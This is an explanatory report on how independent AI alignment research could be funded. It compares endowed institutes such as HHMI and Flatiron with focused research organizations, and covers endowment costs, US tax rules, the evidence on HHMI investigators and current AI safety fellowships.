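# Endowed institutes and focused research organizations as models for independent alignment research

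## What research independence means and what it costs

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and on checking whether they do. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do a good deal of it because they have the models and the computers. But they also sell the systems they study, and their managers decide which findings become public and which teams grow. A researcher who wants to check these companies' claims, or to spend years on a problem that no company expects to profit from, has reason to work elsewhere. Some work in universities and government bodies, others in nonprofit institutes.

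A nonprofit institute needs an income, and other sciences have experimented with ways of providing one for more than a century. Two models are near opposite ends of the range. An endowed institute lives on the returns from its own invested money and has no planned end. A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit team, run like a start-up, with a fixed term and one defined technical goal that yields a public good. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) argue that venture capital and industry have poor incentives to build research tools that everybody can use. They work at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches FROs, and are now exploring whether FROs could help control AI systems. A call for proposals they issued with ARIA, a British government research funder, already included mathematics for safe AI as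 a theme.

### Three kinds of independence

An independent institute can choose its research, publish unwelcome results and survive the loss of any one backer. These freedoms often come apart.

Funders advertise the freedom to choose research problems more than any other part of research independence. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that employs biomedical scientists, sums up its approach as "people, not projects". It picks a scientist and lets that person choose the problem. This kind of person-based appointment gives a researcher several years of support that isn't tied to a proposed project. For an ordinary project grant, the applicant describes the work in advance and reviewers judge the description.

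The Flatiron Institute in New York, a centre for computational science, offers similar freedom under a very different owner. Jim Simons, a mathematician who made a fortune in hedge funds, built it inside his family's foundation rather than pay a university to host it. He wanted to take part in the exchange of ideas, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Flatiron Institute* (2020). He helped to recruit the head of each centre and then, as he put it, "let them carry the ball". Flatiron's scientists do not have to seek grants.

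The institutes also differ in how secure their funding is. Flatiron is an internal division of a private foundation with its own board of trustees, according to the Simons Foundation's *About*. The foundation holds the money, so a change of mind there would affect Flatiron directly. HHMI doesn't rely on a backer in this way. It is funded mainly by its own investments and generally refuses donations, according to HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), and its trustees serve five-year terms. The Santa Fe Institute, a small centre in New Mexico for the study of complex systems, has more backers, but they are less secure. During a market slump its president, Geoffrey West, suspended building work and began renegotiating visitors' fees as a precaution. West told The Scientist's *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times* that private sources supplied about two thirds of the institute's funding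 and government grants the rest. Having many donors protects an institute when one of them leaves, but helps much less when a falling market makes all of them poorer at once.

Freedom to publish matters a great deal in alignment research. It gets less attention in the older sciences, where funders seldom have a commercial stake in the results. An alignment institute might find that a developer's model behaves dangerously, or that a method its main donor believes in does not work. Money alone does not secure the freedom to publish such findings. A group that studies a developer's unreleased models needs that developer's permission, whoever pays the salaries, and the developer can attach conditions or refuse access next time. A large endowment would make an institute less vulnerable to funding cuts, but it would still depend on companies for access to some of the things it most needs to study.

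### Four choices that define a research structure

Research institutes differ mainly in who owns the money, who chooses the research, how long the appointments and the organization last, and where people work.

Some institutes own the money they run on, while others depend on a yearly allowance. HHMI had net assets of $27.6 billion in August 2025, which also support Janelia, its research campus in Virginia. The Max Planck Society, a network of basic-research institutes, gets most of its income from the German federal and state governments, according to its *Director at Max Planck*. Donors promised more than $650 million to the Arc Institute, a biomedical institute in California, at its launch in 2021, according to the institute's announcement. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle began in 2014 with a single patron, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, whose wealth paid for it. Ai2's *About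 us* lists a trustee of the Paul G. Allen Trust among its board members.

People at more than one level of an organization can choose its research. A Max Planck director sets the priorities of a whole department. HHMI runs competitions to pick research areas for its Janelia campus, which says it pursues one to three at a time, and group leaders then find their own problems within those areas. An FRO's founders have the least freedom after launch, because the team exists to reach one goal, but they do have some. Marblestone and colleagues began with fixed numerical milestones of the kind that US defence research agencies write into contracts, and found that these did not suit research whose path nobody could forecast. They now keep the overall aim steady and revise the near-term goals several times a year.

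The length of a researcher's appointment is separate from the lifespan of the organization. HHMI investigators serve seven years and can renew without limit. An investigator who fails a review gets two more years of support to wind down the laboratory. Janelia offers group leaders up to ten years, with a review at five, while its research areas last fifteen. At Arc, core investigators hold renewable eight-year terms, according to the Arc Institute. In a job advertisement for Flatiron, the Simons Foundation offers associate research scientists three years and up to three more, and sets no limit for research scientists. When a Max Planck director retires, the society closes the department and generally reopens it for a successor with a different programme. This lets a permanent organization drop old subjects without dismissing anyone senior. An FRO team has three to seven years in total.

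Where researchers work affects what they can fall back on. HHMI investigators keep their laboratories and academic posts at their home institutions, so losing their HHMI appointment need not end their careers. Janelia's group leaders move to its campus and do no teaching. They start with only two paid scientists each and draw on shared support teams. Arc combines the two arrangements, since its core investigators work in its building and may also hold faculty positions at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco.

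| Structure | Who owns the money | Who chooses the research | How long | Where people sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI investigators | HHMI, as endowment | The investigator | 7 years, renewable; HHMI open-ended | Home universities and hospitals |
| Janelia | HHMI, as endowment | HHMI picks areas, group leaders pick problems | Up to 10 years; areas 15; campus open-ended | HHMI's campus in Virginia |
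| Flatiron | Simons Foundation | Centre heads and their scientists | 3 to 6 years, or no limit; institute open-ended | The foundation's building in New York |
| Max Planck | Mostly federal and state governments | Each director | Until the director retires; society open-ended | The society's institutes, mostly in Germany |
| Santa Fe | The institute, from donors, grants and companies | Resident and visiting scientists | Varied terms; institute open-ended | Small core on site, most faculty elsewhere |
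| Arc | Arc, from donors' gifts | The core investigator | 8 years, renewable; institute open-ended | Arc's laboratories; university posts allowed |
| Ai2 | Ai2, with Paul Allen as founding patron | Management, under a board | No fixed end | Seattle |
| FROs | The FRO, from gifts sized to the project | Founders, within one agreed goal | 3 to 7 years for team and organization | One team of 10 to 30 people |

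### What an endowment costs

The price of permanence follows from a short formula:

capital needed = yearly budget / payout rate

The payout rate is the share of its endowment that an institute spends each year. An institute with an annual budget of $30 million needs an endowment of $600 million at a payout rate of 5%, or $750 million at 4%. Funding the same budget for five years costs $150 million, or about $130 million if the unspent money earns 5% a year above inflation.

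An institute that wants its endowment to keep its purchasing power can pay out only what its investments return after fees and inflation. A 5% payout with 3% inflation therefore requires returns of roughly 8% a year after fees. Carnegie Science, an endowed American research institution, has kept to a 5% spending rate since 1998, and its investments returned 9.3% in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Stewardship of a Legacy*. HHMI's expenses in the year to August 2025 were $1.05 billion, or 4.1% of its net assets at the start of that year, while its investments returned about 12%. Those were good years for markets. A 20% fall would cut a $600 million endowment to $480 million and a 5% payout from $30 million to $24 million, which for a research group would mostly mean employing fewer people.

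An endowment can also be harder to spend than cash. HHMI could not redeem $16.9 billion of its investments, about 62% of the total, within a year. This is manageable for HHMI because its remaining liquid assets would cover eleven years of expenses. A smaller institute with the same mix of investments would find it hard to spend its whole endowment quickly, which an alignment institute might want to do if forecasters came to expect faster AI progress.

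Janelia lists its operating budget as $130 million a year in an undated flyer. Funding that at a 5% payout would take an endowment of $2.6 billion. The $650 million that Arc's donors promised would yield $32.5 million a year forever at 5%, or $81 million a year if Arc spent it all over a single eight-year term. Marblestone and colleagues looked for FRO projects that needed a total of $20 million to $50 million. A team that spent $35 million over five years would use $7 million a year, and endowing it permanently would cost $140 million, four times its five-year budget.

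Endowing the $30 million-a-year institute takes $450 million more than funding it for five years. The extra money pays for every year after the fifth and protects the institute from its patron, who can stop a yearly payment but normally cannot take back an endowment. The full $600 million could instead support a group four times as large for five years, at $120 million a year. The better choice depends on how much alignment research will still matter from the sixth year on, and on whether later donors would step in if the first one paid for only five years.

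### Legal forms in the United States

US tax law affects both the payout and the control of the money. It treats a charity as a private foundation unless the charity fits one of several excluded categories. Private foundations face stricter rules than public charities because they typically have a narrow base of support and control.

The main rule is a minimum payout, which the IRS (2026), the US tax authority, restated in a private ruling of April 2026. Each year a foundation must distribute 5% of the market value of its assets, minus certain taxes, or pay a penalty tax. The asset value excludes property that the foundation uses directly for its charitable work and any debt it took on to buy the rest. Spending above the minimum can reduce the requirement over the following five years. A foundation with $600 million in investments that paid out $50 million in one year could set the extra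 $20 million against later years. Foundations may spend as fast as they wish, and the IRS's *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022* (2026) reports a median payout rate of 5.71%. Foundations also pay a 1.39% tax on investment income, which is small beside the payout, at about $580,000 on an income of $42 million.

The payout rule gives a patron's foundation a reason to give up control of a new alignment institute it endows, if it wants to count the gift towards its 5%. A foundation may count money it spends on its own charitable work, so research in an in-house division like Flatiron qualifies. But it may not normally count a grant to a separate organization it controls, unless the recipient passes the money on in time.

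An institute that does its own research can instead qualify as a private operating foundation. The IRS requires it to spend at least 85% of its net income or of 5% of its investments, whichever is less, directly on its own activities, and to pass one further test based on its assets, endowment or support. The required spending is at most about 4.25% of investments, or $25.5 million for a $600 million endowment.

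Public charities do not face the 5% rule, but an institute with a single patron will struggle to qualify as one through its donations. Under the usual test, set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Form 990* (2008), at least a third of an organization's support must normally come from government or the general public. An organization that gets as little as 10% from these sources can still pass if other facts about it are favourable. Finding several backers helps an institute to pass the test and to survive the loss of one of them.

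HHMI is a public charity even though it is funded by its investments and takes almost no gifts. *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, a profile by the data company Impala, lists the investigator programme and Janelia as the activities of a medical research organization, a category that does not depend on broad public support. The IRS's *Definition of section 170(b)(1)(A) organization* (2010) requires such an organization to conduct medical research itself, continuously and together with a hospital. An organization meets the active-research test if it devotes more than half of its assets to that research or spends at least 3.5% of its endowment on it each year. Grants to other organizations do not count. HHMI therefore has a legal as well as a scientific reason to employ investigators and pay their universities for laboratory space instead of making grants.

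The difference in legal form is worth a lot of money. Five percent of HHMI's investments would be about $1.37 billion, some 30% more than its total expenses in 2025. An alignment institute could hardly qualify the same way, since the regulation defines medical research as the study of human diseases and impairments. It could realistically raise money from enough sources to be a public charity, accept the rules for foundations, or operate within an organization whose tax status is already settled.

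### What the evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence about these structures are useful for different questions. Statistical studies compare the output of many scientists under one arrangement with that of similar scientists under another, such as HHMI investigators and scientists who live on project grants. Only these studies can measure the size of an effect, but selection can bias them. HHMI appoints researchers who are already established, so the fact that more than 30 current or former investigators have won Nobel Prizes is weak evidence of what the appointment added.

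Institutional records such as audited accounts, appointment rules and tax filings are good evidence of who owned the money, how much an institute spent and on what terms it hired, but poor evidence of whether these arrangements improved the research. An institute's descriptions of its own freedom need more caution. The Max Planck Society promises directors "complete scientific freedom" on a page that recruits directors, and the Simons Foundation's account of Flatiron comes from an anniversary book. Such sources can show what an institute offers, but not how it behaves when a scientist finds something the funder dislikes.

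Case histories can show step by step how an institute's structure held or gave way after its founder died or its backers withdrew. A single case shows that an outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs. Institutes that lasted also leave more records than those that closed, so the available cases probably overrepresent them.

Formal models of how fast a fund should spend rely on assumptions about investment returns, the value of early and late research, and when AI might match the best human experts. These assumptions are guesses even when the calculations are exact, so the models are often most useful for finding which assumptions change the answer.

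Existing alignment institutes provide the most directly relevant evidence, but only over a short period. Researchers can observe who funds them now, what conditions come with the money and how they get access to models. The field is too young to show what alignment institutes are like thirty years after their founders have gone, so evidence on that question has to come from other sciences.

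## How HHMI investigators compare with grant-funded scientists

The best-known test of "people, not projects" compares HHMI investigators with biologists who relied mainly on project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) estimated that an HHMI appointment nearly doubled a scientist's output of very highly cited papers. The economists had reason to expect some effect, because HHMI gives its scientists long terms and tolerates early failure. But HHMI also pays them well and selects them carefully, and either of these could produce a similar pattern.

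### How an appointment works

HHMI has changed how it selects investigators since the scientists in that study joined. In the early 1990s, universities nominated the candidates, and each university could put forward only a few. A jury first narrowed the list, mostly by visible achievements. It favoured candidates with NIH grants, which it took as a sign of management ability, and looked for a high-impact paper written without the candidate's former mentor. The jury then studied the remaining candidates' records and plans in depth.

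Scientists can now apply without a nomination, according to eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open* (2019). They must have held their first independent faculty post for at least seven years, but HHMI sets no upper limit on career stage and does not ask for particular subjects. Nearly 1,000 eligible scientists applied in the 2024 competition, according to UMass (2024). An advisory panel and HHMI's scientific leaders judged them, partly on how they mentored younger scientists and shared their work. HHMI now holds the competition every five years, and the next one opens in September 2027, according to UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions*.

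A successful candidate becomes an HHMI employee without moving. HHMI pays the salary, benefits and a research budget, and considers separate requests for expensive equipment. In 2021 this support was $9 million per investigator over seven years, or about $1.3 million a year, according to *How a Massive Science Funder Gives Biomedical Researchers Leeway to Work*. *NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) reports that the R01, the NIH's standard project grant, averaged $1.7 million over three to five years. That is roughly $340,000 to $570,000 a year, though a laboratory can hold several R01s, and HHMI investigators may apply for them too.

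HHMI first gave a whole group of new investigators seven-year terms in 2018, up from five, the American Society for Cell Biology reported. Most of the scientists Azoulay and colleagues studied also had initial terms of five years, while junior faculty had three and full professors seven.

At the time of the study, an investigator seeking renewal submitted a short research plan and only five papers from the previous five years, then defended their work in person before a panel of senior scientists from outside HHMI. New investigators published an average of 29 papers over five years, so the five-paper limit meant that a long list of minor papers did not help. The first review was lenient. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at that point and 28.3% of the remainder at the second review, so about 61% of investigators reached a third term. Investigators' numbers of papers and highly cited papers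 predicted whether they would pass the second review but not the first, which suggests that HHMI tolerated a slow start in practice, as its policy stated.

Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, investigators who fail a review keep their full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget during a two-year wind-down. Including those two years, a new investigator who keeps an active laboratory can count on about nine years of support. At the end of the wind-down, HHMI can give up to $500,000 of the investigator's unspent budget to the university for their continued research. Investigators who have passed at least two reviews can ask to skip the next one and take up to five final years instead, but they cannot change their minds later.

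### Why long terms might encourage exploration

Researchers often have to choose between a method they know works and one nobody has tried. The untried method will probably look worse at first, even if it is better in the long run. A scientist whose funding depends on results in three years has good reason to avoid it.

Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists, had earlier worked out that a contract encourages people to take the risk if it tolerates early failure and rewards later success. The funder has to commit to this in advance, because dismissing someone after a poor start may look sensible at the time. If researchers expect to be dismissed for early failure, they will avoid risk from the beginning. Quick, detailed feedback also helps, since it lets them drop a bad idea sooner.

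This is an argument for long terms. Azoulay and colleagues added a separate argument for letting researchers change projects, using a model with two periods. A conventional project succeeds with a known probability p₁ in each period. A new project has an unknown probability of success, p₂, whose expected value is lower than p₁. But a success in the first period would raise the researcher's estimate of p₂ above p₁. If the researcher has no personal preference between the projects, the new one is worth trying when:

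E[p₂] × (E[p₂ | success] − p₁) > p₁ − E[p₂]

The right side is what the researcher expects to lose in the first period by trying the new project. The left side is the expected gain from continuing with it if it works.

Suppose the conventional project succeeds half the time, the new one has an expected success rate of 40%, and a first success would raise that estimate to 90%. Two periods of conventional work yield 1.0 successes on average. A project grant that commits the researcher to the new project for both periods yields 0.8. A researcher who can return to conventional work after a failure expects 1.06 successes, and so has reason to try the new project. Funding lasts equally long in all three cases, so the gain comes entirely from the freedom to switch.

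In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects at the University of Utah. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, on targeting genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH funded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop that project. He put nearly all his laboratory's effort into it instead, had strong results within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Capecchi has said that a failure would have ended his NIH funding. Still, an NIH project grant paid for the work, and nobody stopped him from spending it on the project the reviewers disliked, though people usually cite the story as an argument against project grants.

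By contrast, a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), which the science blog Nintil discusses, supports starting many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that the model takes the supply of projects as fixed. If scientists propose their boldest ideas only when they expect to have time for them, a funder that ends projects early will receive fewer bold proposals. The two models differ mainly in whether they assume that a funder's patience changes what people propose, and only evidence about researchers' behaviour can settle that.

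### The comparison with prize winners

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, from five charities. HHMI's runners-up would have been the most natural comparison group, but the researchers had no data on them. The prizes also go to promising life scientists at leading universities, but they are small and last only a few years. A Pew scholar received $60,000 a year for four years and still needed NIH grants to keep a laboratory running.

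The HHMI group had a stronger record before appointment. Its members had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners, and had received about a third more NIH money. The two groups' earlier work was about equally novel, judging by the age of the keywords on their papers.

To deal with the gap, the economists estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment (the propensity score) from their publications, NIH funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI investigators. In one version, a prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counts fully, while one with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. They also removed four HHMI investigators whose records were too strong for any prize winner to match and 45 prize winners with almost no chance of appointment, which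 left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

Second, they compared changes in output instead of levels. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the prize winners' output from the change in each investigator's output after the appointment date, over the same years. This removes any fixed difference between people, such as talent or diligence, but still assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without HHMI. The economists' preferred estimate combines both steps, comparing the investigators' change with that of prize winners who had similar records.

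| Papers per scientist | HHMI advantage with no adjustment for selection | Difference-in-differences | Difference-in-differences with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 25% by citations | 67% | 24% | 31% |
| Top 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 162% | 44% | 97% |

With every method, the effect is much larger for the most cited papers than for papers in general. The size of the effect is far less certain. For the top 1%, the standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 23% to 215% for the preferred estimate and about 8% to 92% for the unweighted difference-in-differences estimate.

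For the first three years after appointment, the weighted groups published top-5% papers at about the same rate, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. This delay fits the theory, since scientists who try something new need time to get results. It also counts somewhat against the idea that HHMI simply picked better scientists, whose advantage might have shown at once. But a bigger budget and better students would also take a few years to have their full effect.

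### Failures and new topics

If HHMI funding encourages exploration, its investigators should also have more failures. The economists counted a paper as a flop if it ranked lower by citations than anything the scientist had published before appointment. They report that HHMI investigators produced 35% more flops than the prize winners, which they argue is hard to explain if HHMI only picks stars and takes credit for their work.

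Some of the increase in flops is expected, because people who publish more papers usually publish more poor ones. The two weighted estimates put the increase in flops at 31% and 37%, while the same methods show about 25% more papers overall, so the share of papers that flopped seems to have risen only a little. Before any adjustment, the two groups had almost the same number of flops, about 3.5 per scientist. The investigators also published more papers in the bottom quarter by citations, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

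The evidence that investigators changed direction is somewhat better. Only 8.5% of the keywords on their later papers had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners, and the difference remained statistically significant after weighting. A wider range of journals cited their work. Their keywords were also newer by about 2.7% in the preferred estimate, or about seven months given an average keyword age of about 23 years. Nintil misreads this proportional coefficient as 0.027 years and dismisses it. Seven months is still a small difference, and only two of the five estimates for keyword age are clearly statistically significant. The others are weak or uncertain.

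NIH reviewers also gave worse scores to HHMI investigators' grant applications than to the prize winners'. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that NIH panels discourage exploratory work. They also mention a simpler possibility, that scientists with HHMI money put less effort into their applications.

### What selection could explain

Weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the data, but HHMI's judges read the candidates' papers, examined their plans and discussed them at length. A statistical model based on publication counts, funding and personal characteristics accounted for only about 16% of the variation in who got appointed. Nintil reasonably doubts that the rest was random. If the judges could recognize scientists who were about to do their best work, those scientists would have improved even without HHMI. The economists accept that they cannot rule this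 out.

The choice between the 44% and 97% estimates depends on how to account for HHMI investigators' unusually high productivity just before their appointment. If some of that productivity was luck, their output would have fallen even without HHMI funding, and a simple before-and-after comparison would understate HHMI's effect. This is a reason to prefer the weighted estimate, which compares them with prize winners who had also been unusually productive.

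But weighting may introduce the opposite error. Nintil compares the matched prize winners to fund managers who have beaten the market for five years. Some are skilled and others were lucky, and past returns alone can't distinguish them. If HHMI's judges were good at spotting the skilled scientists, more of the lucky ones would be left in the comparison group. Their output would later decline, making HHMI's effect look too large. In the economists' graph, the matched prize winners' output of highly cited papers does fall over time.

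A crude check is to subtract the average number of top-1% papers before appointment from the career totals. Investigators averaged 8.5 such papers before appointment and 12.5 afterwards, while the prize winners went from 3.7 to 4.2, so the ratio between the groups grew by about 30%. This calculation ignores everything the economists tried to correct for, but it suggests that a near doubling depends heavily on the weighting.

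Self-selection may also matter more now than it did for the scientists in the study. The economists argued that adventurous scientists could not choose to enter the programme, because universities made the nominations. Nintil replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate accordingly. Scientists now apply for themselves, so anyone who repeated the study with recent investigators would find it even harder to separate the programme's effect from the applicants' ambitions.

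### What money could explain

HHMI investigators received less NIH money over their careers than the prize winners, about $4.3 million against $5.2 million, but their HHMI budgets gave them more to spend overall. Azoulay and colleagues say that HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The researchers cannot tell how much of the extra output came from the extra money. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren had found that additional R01 funding raised citations very little. If that held here, HHMI's terms would explain more of the effect, but Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to such an elite group.

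The appointment attracts people as well as money. The 73 investigators trained 83 younger scientists who went on to win early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90. Talented students probably sought out HHMI laboratories and improved the work there. Prestige alone seems to matter less. A separate study by Azoulay and two other colleagues found that news of an appointment only modestly raised citations to papers the investigator had already written.

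The NIH Director's Pioneer Award offers a partial test of whether the length of support matters. It gives selected scientists about $700,000 a year and broad freedom, but it ends after five years and they cannot renew it. In their 2012 essay, Azoulay and colleagues predicted that the time limit would weaken the award's effect, since recipients know they must soon compete for ordinary grants again.

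An evaluation that Nintil reviews compared 35 Pioneers from 2004 to 2006 with HHMI investigators, Pioneer finalists and R01 grant holders, using citations and 94 experts' ratings of 1,923 papers. Pioneers did about as well as HHMI investigators overall, although the experts rated the HHMI papers somewhat higher. Both groups did better than the finalists and the R01 holders. If a long, renewable term were the main cause of HHMI's results, the Pioneers should have lagged further behind. However, the comparison has a selection problem, because even the finalists had slightly weaker citation records than the Pioneers before the award.

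The Pioneers looked less impressive when the evaluators accounted for cost. The same money spent on randomly chosen R01 grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most random selections, more total citations. But the Pioneers' best papers were cited more than the best papers from the random grants. Whether the award was good value therefore depends on how much a funder prefers a few outstanding results to a larger number of ordinary ones.

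Many scientists also pursue their ideas without special funding. Of the applicants who failed to win a Pioneer award, 80% went ahead with at least part of the proposed research and 24% with all of it, using other grants or none.

HHMI's whole package of money, time, freedom and status probably raised the output of already excellent biologists, especially of their most cited work. Nobody has measured how much of this came from the longer term. The economists compared one complete package with another, so even a perfect correction for selection would not have isolated the effect of seven-year terms rather than five-year ones.

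The gap between the packages has also changed. Azoulay and colleagues describe the typical R01 as lasting three years, based on grants going back to about 1970. Nintil finds that fewer than 10% now run for three years or less and that five years is normal. But R01s have become harder to get in the past two years. The NIH awarded nearly 12% fewer grants in the 2026 financial year than in the year before President Trump took office, according to an analysis by US medical colleges reported in the Academy's *Academy Update* (2026), a newsletter for radiology researchers.

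### Who can use this model

Funders who back people must judge them well, which takes a lot of expert time. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science funding for over twenty years, told new staff to visit scientists in their laboratories and homes and to build up confidential contacts who would speak frankly about young researchers. He also advised them to fund only candidates they had no doubts about. A small foundation can work this way, but the method favours people the foundation's contacts already know.

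Azoulay and colleagues were cautious about expanding HHMI's approach for similar reasons. They had studied exceptionally promising scientists, and the results might not hold for others. The detailed feedback also depends on a limited supply of eminent reviewers, so its quality could fall if the programme grew. A public agency also has to spread money across many institutions and defend its decisions to politicians, which is easier when it judges proposals instead of people. Canada's government health research agency put about a sixth of its budget into seven-year Foundation Grants to individuals, then closed the scheme over concerns about how the money was divided by sex, field and institution. Nintil found no analysis of whether the grants had improved the research.

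A randomized trial could answer much of what remains uncertain. In their 2012 essay, Azoulay and colleagues urged the NIH to run such trials and suggested a new ten-year grant with a review after five years. A funder with more good finalists than places could choose among them by lottery, then follow both the winners and the others. To measure the effect of term length, it could give the winners equal yearly budgets and assign some of them five years and others ten.

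### From established biologists to a young field

Alignment research differs from biology in ways that affect both how funders choose people and how they measure success. The HHMI investigators in the study had published an average of 33 papers before their appointment. Alignment is a young field and few people in it have such a record, so a funder has to rely more on personal judgement and will make more mistakes. HHMI faces this problem with its Freeman Hrabowski Scholars, who have up to seven years' experience as faculty. It funds them for five years, renewable once for another five. This limits how much HHMI spends on a poor choice, but the scheme is too new to show how its scholars compare with similar scientists on ordinary grants.

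Citations are also a doubtful measure of alignment research. In biology they show, with some delay, which results other scientists found useful. An alignment method could be widely cited because it is easy to build on, yet still fail on more capable AI systems. Evidence that a popular method doesn't work might be more useful than another highly cited extension of it.

In the economists' model of switching between projects, this matters for exploration as well as evaluation, because trying something new is worthwhile when an early success is a reliable sign that the approach works. In the earlier example, a first success raised the estimated chance of further success from 40% to 90%. If it raised the estimate only to 55%, because a good result in a small experiment was weak evidence, a researcher who was free to switch could expect 0.92 successes from exploring, compared with 1.0 from conventional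 work. The freedom to switch would no longer be enough to make the new project worthwhile. An alignment funder may therefore need to fund both longer appointments and better tests of whether methods work.

HHMI investigators took four or five years to outperform the prize winners, even with established laboratories and experienced staff. Alignment researchers might need less time, since computer experiments can be faster than biology experiments. But a funder who expects the most important decisions about AI to come within three years cannot count on seeing similar benefits in time. The case for long appointments is stronger if alignment problems remain unsolved for a decade or more, and for researchers whose questions will still matter then.

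## Long-term appointments for alignment researchers

No funder appears to have given alignment researchers appointments as long as HHMI's. The best available guides are the terms of existing, shorter AI fellowships and a survey of how scientists respond to longer grants.

### What longer grants change

The comparison between HHMI and the NIH could not separate the effects of funding length and funding size. Myers and Tham (2023) separated them with thought experiments in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 of the largest US research institutions and analysed the answers of 4,175 who did research.

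In the first experiment, each professor imagined receiving a grant to spend on any research. The economists randomly set its size between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Professors picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would allow: riskier projects, faster work, less familiar topics, larger versions of current projects, or more accurate results.

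The economists estimate that lengthening a grant from three years to seven would lower the share of professors who chose faster work by about five percentage points, from an average of 36%. The average effect on risk-taking was too small to distinguish from zero, but the same change would raise interest in riskier projects by about eight points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Neither grant length nor size had a clear effect on interest in accuracy, and larger grants mainly encouraged professors to expand the projects they already had.

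The second experiment put a price on time. Professors saw a grant of two to five years and stated how much money would make a longer grant, of six to ten years, equally attractive. On average they would give up about $57,000 for each extra year, from a grant averaging $782,000. Without the tenth of professors who were most willing to trade money for time, the figure was $34,000. Myers and Tham summarized the answers with a formula:

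value of a grant = (total dollars)^0.77 × (years)^0.23

By this formula, $1 million over three years is worth about as much to a professor as $775,000 over seven. To get the longer term, the professor would accept a cut of about two-thirds in the yearly budget, but less than a quarter in the total.

These answers are hypothetical and come from the 3% of professors who completed the survey, though their funding and publication records were similar to those of the rest. Most professors also have a university salary and treat any one grant as part of a larger income. An alignment researcher whose whole job depends on a grant would probably value extra years more. The difference between tenured and untenured professors suggests that a long grant does little to make researchers bolder unless their jobs are also secure. An HHMI-style appointment might provide both long-term funding and job security,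 because the funder employs the researcher, but the survey did not test that combination.

### The nearest existing programmes

AI2050 is the closest large programme to HHMI's model. It belongs to Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Schmidt Sciences selects fellows through closed nominations and funds them to work on its list of hard problems in AI. The work must be open-source and published. Senior fellows qualify through their past contributions, while early career fellows hold postdoctoral or pre-tenure posts.

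The 2026 AI2050 cohort has six senior and 22 early career fellows, who will receive up to $16 million over three years, according to Kohlhaas (2026), in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*. They may get more for computing and joint projects. A senior fellowship pays $1 million, according to UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*. That leaves an average of at most about $450,000 for each early career fellow, or $150,000 a year. Schmidt Futures announced that early career fellows in the 2024 cohort could receive up to $300,000 over two years. The programme has therefore lengthened its early career awards without changing the yearly amount much.

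AI2050 is only partly person-based, because each fellow has a named project, and the program's scope is much wider than alignment. One 2026 fellow plans to audit whether AI systems' actions are justified, and another is working on excessive trust between AI agents, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery* describes a third fellow's work on scarce data in drug discovery.

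Fellowships dedicated to AI safety pay less and mostly go to people at the start of their careers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, has offered postdoctoral researchers $80,000 a year for up to three years, plus $10,000 for research expenses. Applicants need a mentor, according to the University at Albany's *The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives its top-ranked doctoral fellows up to $40,000 a year towards living costs, also for up to three years, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

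AI developers offer much shorter terms. Anthropic's fellowships last four months, and OpenAI (2026) scheduled its first safety fellowship to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027.

Other funders pay for projects. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million created by the UK AI Security Institute, typically gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The fund's Canadian projects receive up to $165,000 a year, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Schmidt Sciences' safety grants can exceed $5 million but last one to three years, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI grant*.

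None of these awards from 2025 and 2026 matches HHMI's seven years. The longest last three.

### What 20 appointments would cost

At HHMI's $9 million per person over seven years, supporting 20 alignment researchers would cost:

20 × $9 million = $180 million

$180 million / 7 years = about $26 million a year

$25.7 million / 5% payout rate = about $514 million of endowment

A funder could pay for a single seven-year term with about $149 million up front, less than a third of the endowment, if the unspent money earned 5% a year above inflation.

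If the first review ended appointments as often as in Azoulay and colleagues' study, about three of the 20 researchers would fail and need two more years of full support. That would add $7.7 million in costs, so the fund would need a reserve or would have to leave their posts empty for a while.

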